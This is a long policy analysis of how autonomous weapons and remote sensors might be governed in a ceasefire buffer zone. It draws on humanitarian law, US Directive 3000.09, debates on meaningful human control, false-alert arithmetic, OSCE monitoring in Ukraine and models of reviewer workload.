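The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objects, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Planners can meet part of this requirement in advance by excluding some kinds of target. Deveraux suggests, for example, that a policy could bar autonomous weapons from engaging people, or wheeled military vehicles that could be mistaken for civilian ones. Confirming that a particular person is a lawful target is much harder. Deveraux cites the philosopher Leonard Kahn, who argues that no algorithm can determine whether someone is a combatant and that machines will struggle to tell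 whether an enemy is wounded or surrendering. Another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, adds that whether someone is a lawful target often depends on political context.

Deveraux replies that software could look for the typical signs of a fighter, such as a weapon, an enemy uniform and presence in an enemy-controlled area. These signs are weak evidence in the buffer zone, where farmers may carry shotguns, a man in uniform may be deserting, and neither army controls the ground. A smuggler with a pistol is ordinarily a civilian and a matter for the police. Sparrow accepts that the question of surrender seldom arises in some military roles, but watching people on foot is not one of them.

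Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) notes that commanders must make this assessment for themselves, though international case law also measures it against what a "reasonable military commander" would decide. Planners can estimate the harm, but the estimate goes out of date. If there are usually two people near a track at night and 40 at noon during the harvest, a permission based on the night figure understates the number of people there at noon by a factor of 20. Planners can also set a ceiling on harm, such as a ban on firing when any civilian is in the line of fire. A ceiling can stop some disproportionate attacks, but an attack below it may still be disproportionate if the military advantage has vanished. If a lorry that carried ammunition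 yesterday is empty today, even slight harm to a bystander may be excessive.

The principle of precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify the target, choose methods and timing that spare civilians, and give warning where circumstances permit. Much of this work should happen before deployment, when headquarters can choose the hours and routes and tell villagers what the loudspeaker warnings mean. But attackers must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Orders written before deployment cannot do this, so someone has to watch for such changes during the operation, and the force has to be able to stop.

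People can decide in advance much of what a force must never do, but fairly little of what it may do to a particular person. This is a strong reason to keep a human in the loop at the armed stations, whatever limits are placed on them.

### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to preserve "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls the term flexible because the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. People may exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually.

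Much of the judgement can therefore consist of setting limits. The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe, geographic area and other constraints consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request operator input, as the 2012 version also required. Deveraux reads this as a duty to self-destruct or return to base when no guidance arrives, which goes beyond the text. The directive doesn't specify the limits in minutes or kilometres, so each commander has to do so. Deveraux counts nearly two dozen uses of "appropriate" in the document and complains that it offers commanders little practical guidance.

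The directive's definitions also show why a limit on target type cannot replace a person's choice of target. An operator may select a particular formation of tanks as a group, but a model of tank is not a specific target group, so someone who approves "any tank of this model" has not selected a target.

Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, though four kinds are exempt. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second.

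| Exempt weapon | What it might be in a buffer zone |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode | An armed station that fires only at targets a person has chosen |
| Operator-supervised, used against equipment to protect a staffed installation or crewed platform from a sudden or massed attack | A gun that shoots down rockets aimed at the command centre |
| Operator-supervised, used against equipment to protect an unmanned vehicle or vessel | A gun that shoots down a drone diving at a ground vehicle |
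| Autonomous, using only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | A jammer that disables a drone |

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the department must notify Congress of any waiver.

If the force in the buffer zone were American, it could deploy without senior review of any of its machines. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so the cameras, drones and ground vehicles would fall outside it. The armed stations would be exempt as semi-autonomous weapons, provided they had no autonomous mode. The directive is about weapons, so this is not a loophole, but the commander's own limits would have to prevent most of the errors that could break the ceasefire.

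The exemption for protecting unmanned vehicles is a poor fit for a buffer zone. It would allow a gun to shoot down the other army's drone without a person's approval, to save a vehicle with nobody in it. The drone might be on an ordinary patrol, and a lost vehicle is easier to replace than a ceasefire. The concept of operations should therefore withhold this permission there, even where national policy allows it.

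The policy is under revision. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed the January 2023 text as the latest version. In early June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report on targeting doctrine. That deadline fell in early September, so a designer has to confirm which version is in force before relying on the 2023 text. The organisation around the policy is changing too. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December that the Pentagon was still working out the new command its secretary had proposed two months earlier.

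### The British debate and the treaty talks

In June 2026, British defence officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One official argued that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". Semafor also noted that drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct human control. But it cited a senior US special operations officer who said troops must be careful that AI delivers violence only where they intend.

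The official's argument has some merit in open war, where a weapon that waits for a person may be useless once the enemy jams its communications link, but it is much weaker in a buffer zone. Legal duties to civilians still apply when the other side ignores them, and an adversary that does not care whether a human approved an action may still use a machine's mistake as a reason to attack. The revised American targeting doctrine, which anticipates AI that initiates actions, acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but, according to NDTV, does not supply them.

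The experts' talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons will continue for two more years and may not produce a binding instrument. A force that deploys before late 2028 may therefore have no new international rule to follow, although existing humanitarian law still applies to it.

The experts do agree on some points. Their 2023 report, which Deveraux quotes, favoured limits on the types of target and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of a weapon's operation. These are nearly the same categories as in the buffer-zone table. States have not agreed on how strict the limits should be, or on what a person must still do once a weapon is operating within them. In 2024, Russia objected to introducing "meaningful human control" into the discussions, arguing that it had no general relation to law.

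### Control or command

"Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier reviews that found four elements in most accounts: operators have the training and information to make sound decisions; they have enough time to understand what is happening and can intervene; the system works predictably and reliably; and people remain accountable for it from design to disposal.

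Devitt reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation associated with the Geneva Conventions, called in 2021 for effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation, and for a ban on autonomous weapons that apply force to people. The ICRC argues that users struggle to anticipate and limit the effects of such weapons.

Hepworth and colleagues think this is the wrong model for armed forces because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They argue that an enemy can attack the radio links that constant supervision depends on, and that direct control loses the speed that made autonomy attractive. Armed forces also assign responsibility through command, which does not require a superior to watch every move.

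The proposed alternative, "meaningful human command", would extend to machines the practice of mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army. The commander would give a machine a purpose, a desired result and an acceptable level of risk, and the machine would choose the method within set constraints.

Devitt had used the term "meaningful human command" three years earlier for a different method, the advance control directive. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. Before a deployment, the commander would work through scenarios with lawyers, engineers and simulation specialists. The resulting document would describe the machine's capabilities, the missions and conditions the commander authorises, the acceptable risks and who is responsible for what.

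Devitt would also use simulation to slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones to suit the people in the planning room. At 40 times normal speed, a quiet ten-hour night in the buffer zone takes 15 minutes, short enough for a commander to watch attentively. Devitt also borrows the medical idea of informed consent. By that standard, a commander who signs after seeing only part of the relevant information has not validly authorised the machine's actions.

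Devitt admits there is a wealth of evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and few conversations cover what eventually happens. She answers that planners can restrict a machine to functions they understand well enough to plan for. This is reasonable for a camera or a loudspeaker, but less so for anything that has to interpret what people are doing.

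The evidence for directing machines by intent is also thin. In a 2020 assessment, Robert Bunker judged that mutual trust does not apply to machines and that shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and initiative apply only in part. Hepworth and colleagues change the last four to a qualified "yes", citing recent advances in AI and what they call a fictional story about a vehicle. Their disagreement with the advocates of control is narrower than it sounds. They accept that meaningful control need not mean remote driving, so both camps could agree on a machine with firm limits, a working stop button and an attentive supervisor. The two camps differ over situations that the orders did not cover.

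### A blocked track

In the story, a commander under fire entrusts an unconscious soldier to an unmanned ground vehicle. The vehicle's software offers three routes, and the commander chooses one partly hidden by trees. The orders put concealment before speed and require the vehicle to send a notification and a recommendation if a deviation adds more than 5% to the journey time. Dust soon slows the vehicle, adding 2 to 3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7%. The vehicle can't get its message through, so it takes the detour without waiting. The commander learns of the detour once it is under way and approves it.

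Hepworth and colleagues treat this as the initiative a commander would expect from a good soldier. The choice is sensible, but the story also shows how easily such orders can go wrong. If the 7% comes on top of the earlier delay, the total is 9 to 10%, almost twice the threshold. The order also required a notification, but in the story the detour needs approval. A limit has to state whether small deviations are counted together, and whether the machine must wait for approval or only report.

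The same problem is harder in the buffer zone. Suppose an unarmed vehicle is taking an injured farmer to a clinic at night when a fallen tree blocks its route. The only way round passes 100 m from the northern army's trenches, inside the 300 m strip. The link to the command centre is down, and nobody had thought about casualties when writing the orders.

If the vehicle acts on the commander's intent, its software has to weigh saving the farmer against keeping the ceasefire, since the commander wanted both. That is a political judgement nobody has delegated to the software. The soldiers in the trenches don't know the commander's intent and see only an unexpected vehicle coming towards them in the dark.

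The supervision the ICRC wants would work well if the link were up. The duty officer could telephone the northern army, explain the trip and send the vehicle through with its lights on. With the link down, a vehicle that needs a person's approval stays where it is, and the farmer may die. An advance control directive would help only if the planners had anticipated this situation, perhaps by agreeing an emergency route. Devitt describes a related case, in which an unmanned vessel passes a stranded boat, and insists that commanders must answer for what a machine fails to do as well as what it does.

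The two cases differ in who bears the risk. The 5% limit protected the commander's own mission, and exceeding it added a few minutes and some risk to a soldier and a machine in the commander's care. The 300 m strip protects people in both armies and in the villages between them, who never agreed to take a risk for this journey. The designer should therefore mark every limit as flexible or firm. A machine may exceed a flexible limit to serve the commander's purpose, but must report doing so as soon as it can. Exceeding a firm limit requires approval from a person with the right authority, whatever the purpose.

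This allows a limited form of mission command in a sensitive environment. Machines can choose their own routes, speeds and camera angles, while people make the decisions that affect the other army or put civilians at risk. The drawback in the farmer's case is that the vehicle waits, so the force needs another way to reach him, such as a human crew on call.

### Who sets the limits and who answers for them

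Deveraux wants American policy to focus on the decisions people make before they activate a weapon. He argues that a human is always in the loop, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and choose when and where to use it. His point about responsibility is sound, but on this definition even a landmine has a human in the loop, so a designer can no longer tell from the phrase whether anyone can stop a particular shot. His four principles are more useful than his redefinition.

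The first is certification. People who plan for or operate autonomous weapons would need special training and a formal qualification that tests them in simulated missions. For the buffer zone, whoever writes the limits should also be certified, because an officer who has never watched the drones in a strong wind may choose 50 m where 300 m is necessary.

Deveraux argues that a lawful plan by a certified staff should satisfy the requirement for human judgement. He would let the level of approval vary with the weapon and the theatre. He warns that setting that level too high would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon. This is a fair concern in a large war, where a brigade cannot wait for the secretary of defense. But in the buffer zone one shot can have strategic consequences, so the allocation table leaves most uses of force to headquarters.

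His principle of restrictions comes closest to the limits in the table. Deveraux would have staffs complete a checklist for each mission that covers flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. He prefers such limits to sweeping bans, which could rule out a weapon where it would be safe. But one of his examples shows how much such limits depend on the setting. Armed drones watch an enemy supply road and may attack if they see three or more vehicles together or a bulk fuel carrier. On a farm road at harvest time, three vehicles together may be neighbours going to the same field, and the tanker may be bringing heating oil to a village. Deveraux also suggests restricting autonomous weapons where an unintended attack could have strategic implications, which would exclude them from most ceasefire lines.

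He proposes that units report and investigate unintended attacks for accountability and share the lessons, perhaps through a database like the US military's aviation safety database. The same procedure should also cover unarmed machines in the buffer zone. If a drone crosses the line, investigators need to know which limits applied at the time, who had set them and whether anyone had changed them since. The command centre should therefore keep every version of the limits, recording which officer approved it and when it took effect and expired.

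## Sensing: how a detection becomes a question for a person

One of the buffer zone's limits requires a machine to stop and refer the decision to a person if it detects a weapon. This works only if the cameras and software can tell a rifle from an irrigation pipe at night and from a distance, and if the result reaches someone who can act on it.

### From a warm shape to an alert

Suppose the warm shape in the field at two in the morning is a man walking. A thermal camera picks him out because it measures the infrared radiation from each point in its view, and he is warmer than the soil. Detection software compares each picture with earlier ones and reports a group of warm points that has moved.

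Tracking software uses a farmer's speed to estimate where he should be in the next picture and looks for a warm shape there. If he spends 40 seconds behind a hedge, the software may lose him and count him as a new object when he comes out. One farmer who walks past six cameras can produce six tracks, so the number of tracked objects can exceed the number of people.

The software then combines sources, which engineers call data fusion. A single camera gives his direction but only a rough distance, while a radar measures distance and speed, so together they can place him on a map. Their clocks have to agree. If the radar's clock is ten seconds out, the camera and radar positions will differ by 15 m for a man walking at 1.5 metres per second, and by 150 m for a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second. The software may then report one object as two.

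Next, a classifier, which is software trained on labelled examples, gives the object a score for each of its labels. The highest score might be for "person carrying a long object". If that score passes a threshold people have chosen, the software sends an alert to the command centre. If it doesn't, the track stays in the recording and probably nobody ever looks at it.

### Where intent enters

These sensors can establish that a warm body of human size is in a certain place, moving at a certain speed and perhaps carrying something a metre long, but not why. Calling the person an "intruder" implies that he has no right to be there, which a camera cannot measure. That judgement comes from an assumption, such as a rule that anyone in the field after dark is an intruder, or from the people who labelled the training pictures.

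The United Nations force in Cyprus has fitted motion sensors to cameras to detect unauthorised movement in the buffer zone, according to Grand-Clément's 2022 study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), *Exploring the Use of Technology for Remote Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification*. The sensors detect only movement, and whether it was authorised depends on a permit or an agreement. Because motion sensors respond to everything that moves, Grand-Clément notes that they may suit only certain places, such as no-contact areas and the surroundings of weapon stores. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to be in those places, so it is fairly safe to assume that movement there is unauthorised, though the same assumption would usually be wrong on farmland.

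Sound has similar limits. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, reported that a week before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a Reuters photographer near the front line heard artillery but could not tell which side had fired.

The designer should therefore have the classifier's labels describe only what is visible, such as "person, long object", and put the context in a separate entry, such as "closed area, no permit on file". A reviewer who knows the permit list is out of date can then reject the assumption that the person has no permit without doubting the visual description.

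### Ten intruders among 10,000 objects

Suppose the force tracks 10,000 objects a day, of which 10 are armed intruders. The classifier catches 95% of the intruders and wrongly flags 1% of everything else.

| | Objects | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed intruders | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Everything else | 9,990 | 99.9 | 9,890.1 |
| Total | 10,000 | 109.4 | 9,890.6 |

Of the 109.4 alerts, 9.5 are real, or about 9%. There are 999 harmless objects for every intruder, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alerts than real ones. The reviewer needs to know the share of alerts that are real. Many people would expect it to be 95%, which is the share of intruders that trigger an alert.

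A manufacturer's accuracy figure can be misleading. The classifier labels 99% of all objects correctly, but useless software that never raised an alert would label 99.9% correctly, because only one object in 1,000 warrants an alert.

Ten armed intruders in a day would be unusually many during a ceasefire. With one a day, just under 1% of alerts are real, and with one every ten days, about one in a thousand is. As the ceasefire holds better, a smaller share of alerts is real, even though the equipment has not changed.

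### Moving the threshold

At a higher threshold, the classifier raises fewer false alerts but misses more intruders. The middle row below shows the classifier already described, and the other two rows show invented settings of the same software.

| Threshold | Intruders caught | Others flagged | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share real | Missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 8 | 10 | 44% | 2 |
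| Middle | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% | 0.5 |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 9.9 | 499.5 | 2% | 0.1 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 1.5 more intruders a day and adds 90 false alerts, or 60 for each extra intruder. Lowering it from middle to low catches 0.4 more and adds 400 false alerts, or about 1,000 for each extra intruder. Whether catching another intruder justifies 60 or 1,000 false alerts depends on what the intruder could do undetected and what the reviewers would otherwise be doing. The local centre, which controls the cameras' sensitivity, should make that judgement, rather than the supplier that delivered the software with a default setting.

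The force can also use different thresholds for different responses. A low score might be enough to turn a second fixed camera towards the object, since that disturbs nobody, while the system would interrupt a reviewer only for a higher score.

### When a second sensor helps

Suppose a second sensor checks every object with the same rates of 95% and 1%, and its mistakes are independent of the first sensor's. If the software raises an alert only when both agree, it catches 10 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 9 intruders, and wrongly flags 9,990 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about one harmless object. About 90% of the alerts are then real, but the force misses roughly one intruder a day instead of one every two days. If either sensor can raise an alert by itself, the force misses only one intruder every 40 days but receives about 199 false alerts a day.

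Two identical cameras on one mast, running the same software, would make much the same mistakes. If their mistakes were exactly the same, requiring both cameras to flag an object would still leave 99.9 false alerts a day. Most real pairs of sensors fall between this case and full independence. Suppose the second sensor also flags half of the harmless objects that the first one wrongly flags, because a hoe resembles a rifle in both images. About 50 false alerts a day are left, and only 15% of alerts are real. If the software assumes that the two sensors are independent, it will show the reviewer a 90% probability that such an alert is right.

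Sensors that work on different principles can still share a weakness. Rain and fog hamper cameras but not radar, according to Grand-Clément, so radar is a good check on a camera in fog. Foliage can hamper both, so they may fail together in an orchard.

The second sensor also has to measure something that helps tell the possible causes apart. A seismic sensor that picks up footsteps can help rule out a swaying branch but not a farmer. The European Leadership Network's *Widening the ceasefire toolkit* proposes seismic and acoustic sensors as a basic layer of coverage and as a backup for cameras, which are easier to sabotage. It bases this on monitoring of the war in Ukraine by NORSAR, a Norwegian research institute, which located artillery and missile strikes from very far away. In the buffer zone, such monitoring would help detect mortar fire but not a man carrying a rifle.

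### What an alert has to show

A reviewer who receives only the words "armed intruder, 93%" can do little except decide whether to believe them. The alert about the man in the field might instead contain the following.

| Part of the alert | Example |
|---|---|
| Raw imagery | Thermal pictures without boxes or labels, starting ten seconds before the detection, and a daylight picture of the same field |
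| Confidence | Of the last 200 alerts like this, 17 showed an armed person |
| Age of the data | The last picture is 90 seconds old, so he may now be 135 m away |
| Alternative explanations | An irrigation pipe, a hoe or a shotgun for wild boar; the field's owner has a permit to water at night |
| What is unknown | Who he is, what he did behind the hedge, and whether a second sensor would agree, since none covers this spot |

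The confidence entry replaces the classifier's score because a score of 0.93 does not mean the alert has a 93% chance of being right. Past alerts give a better estimate, but only if someone has checked and recorded how they turned out.

The age of the data matters most when a map combines several sources. Satellites pass over at set times, so one symbol may come from a satellite image that is hours old while the symbol next to it comes from a live camera. The map should display these symbols differently.

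The last entry has to show whether a sensor covered an area and found nothing, or no sensor covered it. The map is blank in both cases, and a reviewer in a hurry may conclude that the field is empty.

### Weather, decoys and the first snow

Bad weather can worsen both of the classifier's error rates. Suppose that in fog it detects 70% of intruders and wrongly flags 3% of other objects. The force then gets 7 true alerts a day and about 300 false ones, so only 2% are real. The number of alerts has almost tripled just when the pictures are hardest to read. Weather can also disable a sensor. The first long-range drones that European monitors flew in Ukraine could not operate in fog or freezing temperatures. Grand-Clément reports that prototype infrasound sensors, which detect explosions from sound too low for people to hear, could not work below –12°C.

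Decoys in open war are often meant to draw fire, but on a ceasefire line a heated dummy beside a fence might draw out a ground vehicle, which the other army could film and call a provocation. The dummy might also keep reviewers busy at one end of the zone while something happens at the other. The force should therefore examine an unexplained shape with fixed cameras before sending any machine towards it, and tell reviewers how many similar alerts the same stretch has produced that night.

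Some conditions are new to the software. A classifier trained on summer pictures may have no example of a farmer in a white cape or a child pulling a sledge. It still has to divide its scores among the labels it knows, and it may give one of them a high score. Software can flag images that differ greatly from the training data, but this check also makes mistakes. After the first snowfall, the local centre should stop relying on the record of past alerts until it has built a new one.

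Reviewers see false alerts, but nothing alerts them to an intruder the system has missed. On an ordinary day, the system leaves an average of 9,890.6 objects unflagged, including 0.5 armed intruders. A reviewer who checked 100 of these objects at random every day would find an intruder about once every 200 days. A much quicker way to test for misses would be to tell both armies, then have soldiers carry rifles past the cameras on known routes.

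### What the monitors in Ukraine detected

Much of the practical experience with unarmed remote monitoring comes from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It sent civilian monitors to Ukraine in March 2014 and began flying drones there that October, after war broke out in the east. *Technological Innovation in the OSCE* (Giardullo, Dorn and Stodilka, 2020) describes how the mission added satellite images, acoustic sensors and fixed cameras along a contact line of about 500 km.

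From July to September 2019, the mission detected more than 50,000 ceasefire violations. It also found weapons in places from which the parties had agreed to withdraw them, 44% of them with long-range drones, 34% with patrols, 14% with small drones, 7% with aerial and satellite images, and 0.4% with medium-range drones. The mission recorded about 60% of all ceasefire violations at night, mostly with technology, because it considered night patrols too dangerous.

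The machines clearly added a lot, but the percentages cover only the weapons the mission found, and nobody knows how many it missed. They also partly reflect the many areas that patrols could not enter because of mines and armed men.

The mission is weaker evidence about automatic classifiers, because people sorted the video. Operators at its technical centre in Kyiv, which received live feeds around the clock, cut out clips of violations, sometimes hundreds in a day. Giardullo and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for any of the sensors.

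The mission was careful about what it claimed to know. One daily report from December 2019 separated the ceasefire violations that cameras had recorded from more than a hundred that monitors had only heard, and it listed some of the weapons as "not known". In 2018, a drone filmed trucks, one carrying an armoured vehicle, entering and leaving Ukraine on a dirt road near the Russian border where there was no crossing point. The mission published the footage and the location. Its mandate did not allow it to say who had violated the ceasefire, even when it could identify them, though readers could often work it out.

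Careful reporting could not make up for the vagueness of the Minsk agreements, which set the terms of the ceasefire. In *Presence without Power*, a policy brief based partly on interviews with former staff, Friedrich and Mackiewicz (2025) count more than 1.5 million recorded violations from 2016 to 2021, or nearly 700 a day, but note that the agreements defined neither the line of contact nor a ceasefire violation. A designer needs both definitions before building software to flag violations. They also conclude that the mission did not deter violence in the long term and was never set up to do so.

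### How the parties obstructed the sensors

In the early years, people shot at or jammed the mission's drones almost twice a week, according to Giardullo and colleagues. The OSCE suspended its long-range flights in August 2016 after what a spokeswoman called a series of hostile acts, according to *International monitor quietly drops drone surveillance of Ukraine war*, the Ukrainian agency UNIAN's account of a Foreign Policy article. The flights resumed in March 2018. The mission painted its drones distinctively and fitted them with transponders so nobody would mistake them for military ones, but attacks continued.

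It was often hard to tell why a drone had disappeared. In October 2018, the OSCE (2018) reported losing one that had been following seven trucks near the Russian border at night. KHPG's *OSCE drone downed after it spotted Russian military movement by night*, an article from a Ukrainian human rights group, says jamming had previously stopped drones from filming such convoys, but acknowledges there was no proof of a deliberate attack. The OSCE reported that another drone stopped communicating shortly after spotting a surface-to-air missile system, which looks suspicious too. But it also lost a drone whose instruments showed that its engine had overheated. In June 2021, the OSCE (2021) blamed jamming for the loss of a drone that was trying to land at its own base in government-controlled territory.

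In the buffer zone, the loss of a drone should therefore produce an alert with the same parts as any other. The reviewer needs to see the drone's last pictures, engine temperature and satellite signal, and the possible causes. Displaying only "drone attacked" would again mean assuming intent.

Fixed cameras were vulnerable too. They stood on mounts about six metres high and needed electricity, which in some places only a generator could reliably supply. People blinded some of them with spotlights and lasers, though the Center for Public Integrity observes that such interference is itself information about what is happening around a camera. Two acoustic sensors were used without clear success. Grand-Clément gives some general reasons: these sensors pick up every sound, need constant power and specialist staff, and are easy to remove.

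### What still needed people on the ground

Grand-Clément reviewed more than 60 ceasefire agreements and interviewed 46 people for the UNIDIR study. She concluded that monitoring by technology alone is feasible but not advisable. Machines are better at observing and recording what happens (monitoring) than at investigating an incident and determining whether it broke the agreement (verification). They are also poor at detecting what happens in private, such as sexual violence, which ceasefire agreements increasingly cover. Her conclusions rest on interviews, documents and a workshop rather than equipment trials, but they fit what happened in Ukraine.

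In *Enabling Peace*, a paper on monitoring a future ceasefire in Ukraine, Kemp (2026) warns that the OSCE mission's experience has limited relevance now because the war and the technology have changed so much. He still expects a mission to need people to judge local conditions, talk to soldiers and villagers, and build trust. Drones have terrorised Ukrainians for years, so someone may have to explain in person why a monitoring drone is overhead. People also have to operate and repair the machines and analyse what they record, and Grand-Clément cautions that this can take more staff than planners expect.

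In the buffer zone, the quickest way to find out about the man in the field may be to telephone the village, but the call can put the person who answers at risk. Grand-Clément describes a plan for civilian monitors in Myanmar's Kachin state to report by mobile phone. The organisers dropped it after an assessment found that it would put the monitors in greater danger, partly because their data would not be secure. The local centre should agree with villagers beforehand how to contact them, and should keep their names out of the alert.

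Kemp also warns against ranking information from machines above information from people, because the parties may then refuse to answer for violations that no sensor recorded. If a farmer calls to report armed men behind his barn, where there is no camera, the duty officer should log the call as an alert and record the time, what the farmer saw and what he could not see.

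## Judgement: how many alerts people can review, and how well

When the farmer reports armed men behind his barn, his call joins a queue for the three reviewers in the local command centre, who may already have several alerts on their screens. A designer can estimate before deployment how long an alert will wait. Predicting how well a reviewer will judge it is harder, and the evidence on that comes from experiments, accidents and war.

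### How many machines one person can supervise

Research on robots began with a simpler question, which is how many machines one person can run at once. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, gave this number its name and related it to how long a robot can work by itself and how long each interaction with it takes. The usual formula is:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can go unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long a person needs to put it right. Suppose a drone can patrol for 12 minutes before it needs a new instruction, which takes the operator 3 minutes to work out and send. The fan-out, or number of drones one operator can handle, is 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5. While the operator deals with one drone, the other four are still within their 12 minutes.

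This assumes that the drones need help one at a time and that the operator notices at once. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) correct the formula by adding waiting time to the interaction time. A drone waits when the operator is busy with another drone or has not noticed the problem. If each drone waits 3 minutes on average, the fan-out falls to 12 ÷ (3 + 3) + 1, or 3 drones.

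They tested the correction on 12 people, most with military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences in two 30-minute sessions, one easier and one harder. Counting the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on how much the software helped. A drone waited 35 seconds on average while the operator dealt with another one, but more than four minutes when the operator had not noticed that it needed help. These unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

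The 36% loss occurred with the most automated software, which armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version of the software, so the exact percentages are not reliable. But they suggest that a designer who wants one person to supervise more machines should worry more about what that person fails to notice than about how fast they work. Even the corrected formula gives only an upper limit. Cook and Smallman noted in 2013 that American attempts to have one operator fly several Predator drones had limited success.

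### The command centre as a queue

Fan-out describes one person with a set of similar machines. In the buffer zone, three reviewers share a stream of alerts from cameras, drones, vehicles and telephones, so a queue is a better model.

At the classifier's middle threshold, the centre gets about 109 alerts a day, or fewer than five an hour. At the low threshold it gets about 509 a day, or 42 an hour during the six busiest hours if half of them arrive then. The calculation below compares busy hours with 30 and 40 alerts. It assumes that alerts arrive at random and that a review takes 4 minutes on average, with many short reviews and a few long ones.

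Thirty alerts an hour take 120 minutes to review. The three reviewers have 180 minutes between them, so on average two of them are busy. An alert has to wait only if it arrives when all three are busy. A standard formula, which Agner Erlang devised for telephone exchanges, uses *a*, the average number of busy reviewers, to give a weight to each possible state of the centre.

| Alerts in the centre | Weight | 30 an hour (*a* = 2) | 40 an hour (*a* = 2.67) |
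|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | *a* | 2 | 2.67 |
| Two | *a*² ÷ 2 | 2 | 3.56 |
| Three or more | (*a*³ ÷ 6) × 3 ÷ (3 − *a*) | 4 | 28.44 |
| Total | | 9 | 35.67 |

At 30 alerts an hour, the chance that all three reviewers are busy is 4 ÷ 9, or 44%. At 40 it is 28.44 ÷ 35.67, or 80%.

Three reviewers can finish at most 45 alerts an hour. When 30 arrive an hour, they have room for 15 more, and delayed alerts wait one-fifteenth of an hour on average, or 4 minutes. Since 44% of alerts are delayed, the average wait over all alerts is about 1.8 minutes. When 40 arrive an hour, there is room for only 5 more. Delayed alerts then wait one-fifth of an hour on average, or 12 minutes, and the average over all alerts is about 9.6 minutes.

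| Alerts an hour | Share of reviewers' time in use | Average wait | Alerts that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44% | 0.4 minutes | 0.3% |
| 30 | 67% | 1.8 minutes | 4% |
| 35 | 78% | 3.7 minutes | 12% |
| 40 | 89% | 9.6 minutes | 35% |
| 44 | 98% | 58 minutes | 81% |

The wait rises steeply because the reviewers can clear a backlog only with their spare capacity. If a herd of deer sets off ten extra alerts, the centre needs about 40 minutes to catch up when alerts normally arrive at 30 an hour, two hours at 40, and ten hours at 44. Another herd may well set off more alerts before the centre catches up. The reviewers also can't use idle time to get ahead on the next rush.

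The model is rough. If every review took exactly 4 minutes, the waits would be about half as long, but real alerts come in clusters, which lengthens the waits, because one gust of wind can shake many hedges at once. The figures are also long-run averages, which the centre would reach only if the rush lasted.

The queue gives reviewers a reason to hurry. At 40 alerts an hour, cutting the average review from 4 minutes to 3 lowers an alert's average wait from 9.6 minutes to 1.3. If the average review took 4.5 minutes, the reviewers would never catch up. A commander who watches only the length of the queue will therefore see rushed reviews as an improvement.

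### Long quiet nights

On most nights the reviewers have too little to do. People who watch for a rare event notice it less reliably as the watch goes on, an effect called vigilance decline. Cummings and Mitchell point out that people lose track of a situation when boredom makes them complacent, as well as when they are overloaded. In 2004, an American general whose air defence crews had shot down friendly aircraft asked army researchers how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

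The problem is worst when the ceasefire holds. Suppose one armed intruder enters the zone every ten days. Staffing three posts around the clock takes 12 reviewers, so each will see a real alert about once every four months, after roughly a thousand false ones. Reviewers therefore get almost no chance to learn what a real alert looks like.

### Following the software, and ignoring it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong alert, or to overlook a man in plain view on the screen because the software has not flagged him.

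Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias in about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. A human analyst or an AI program then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

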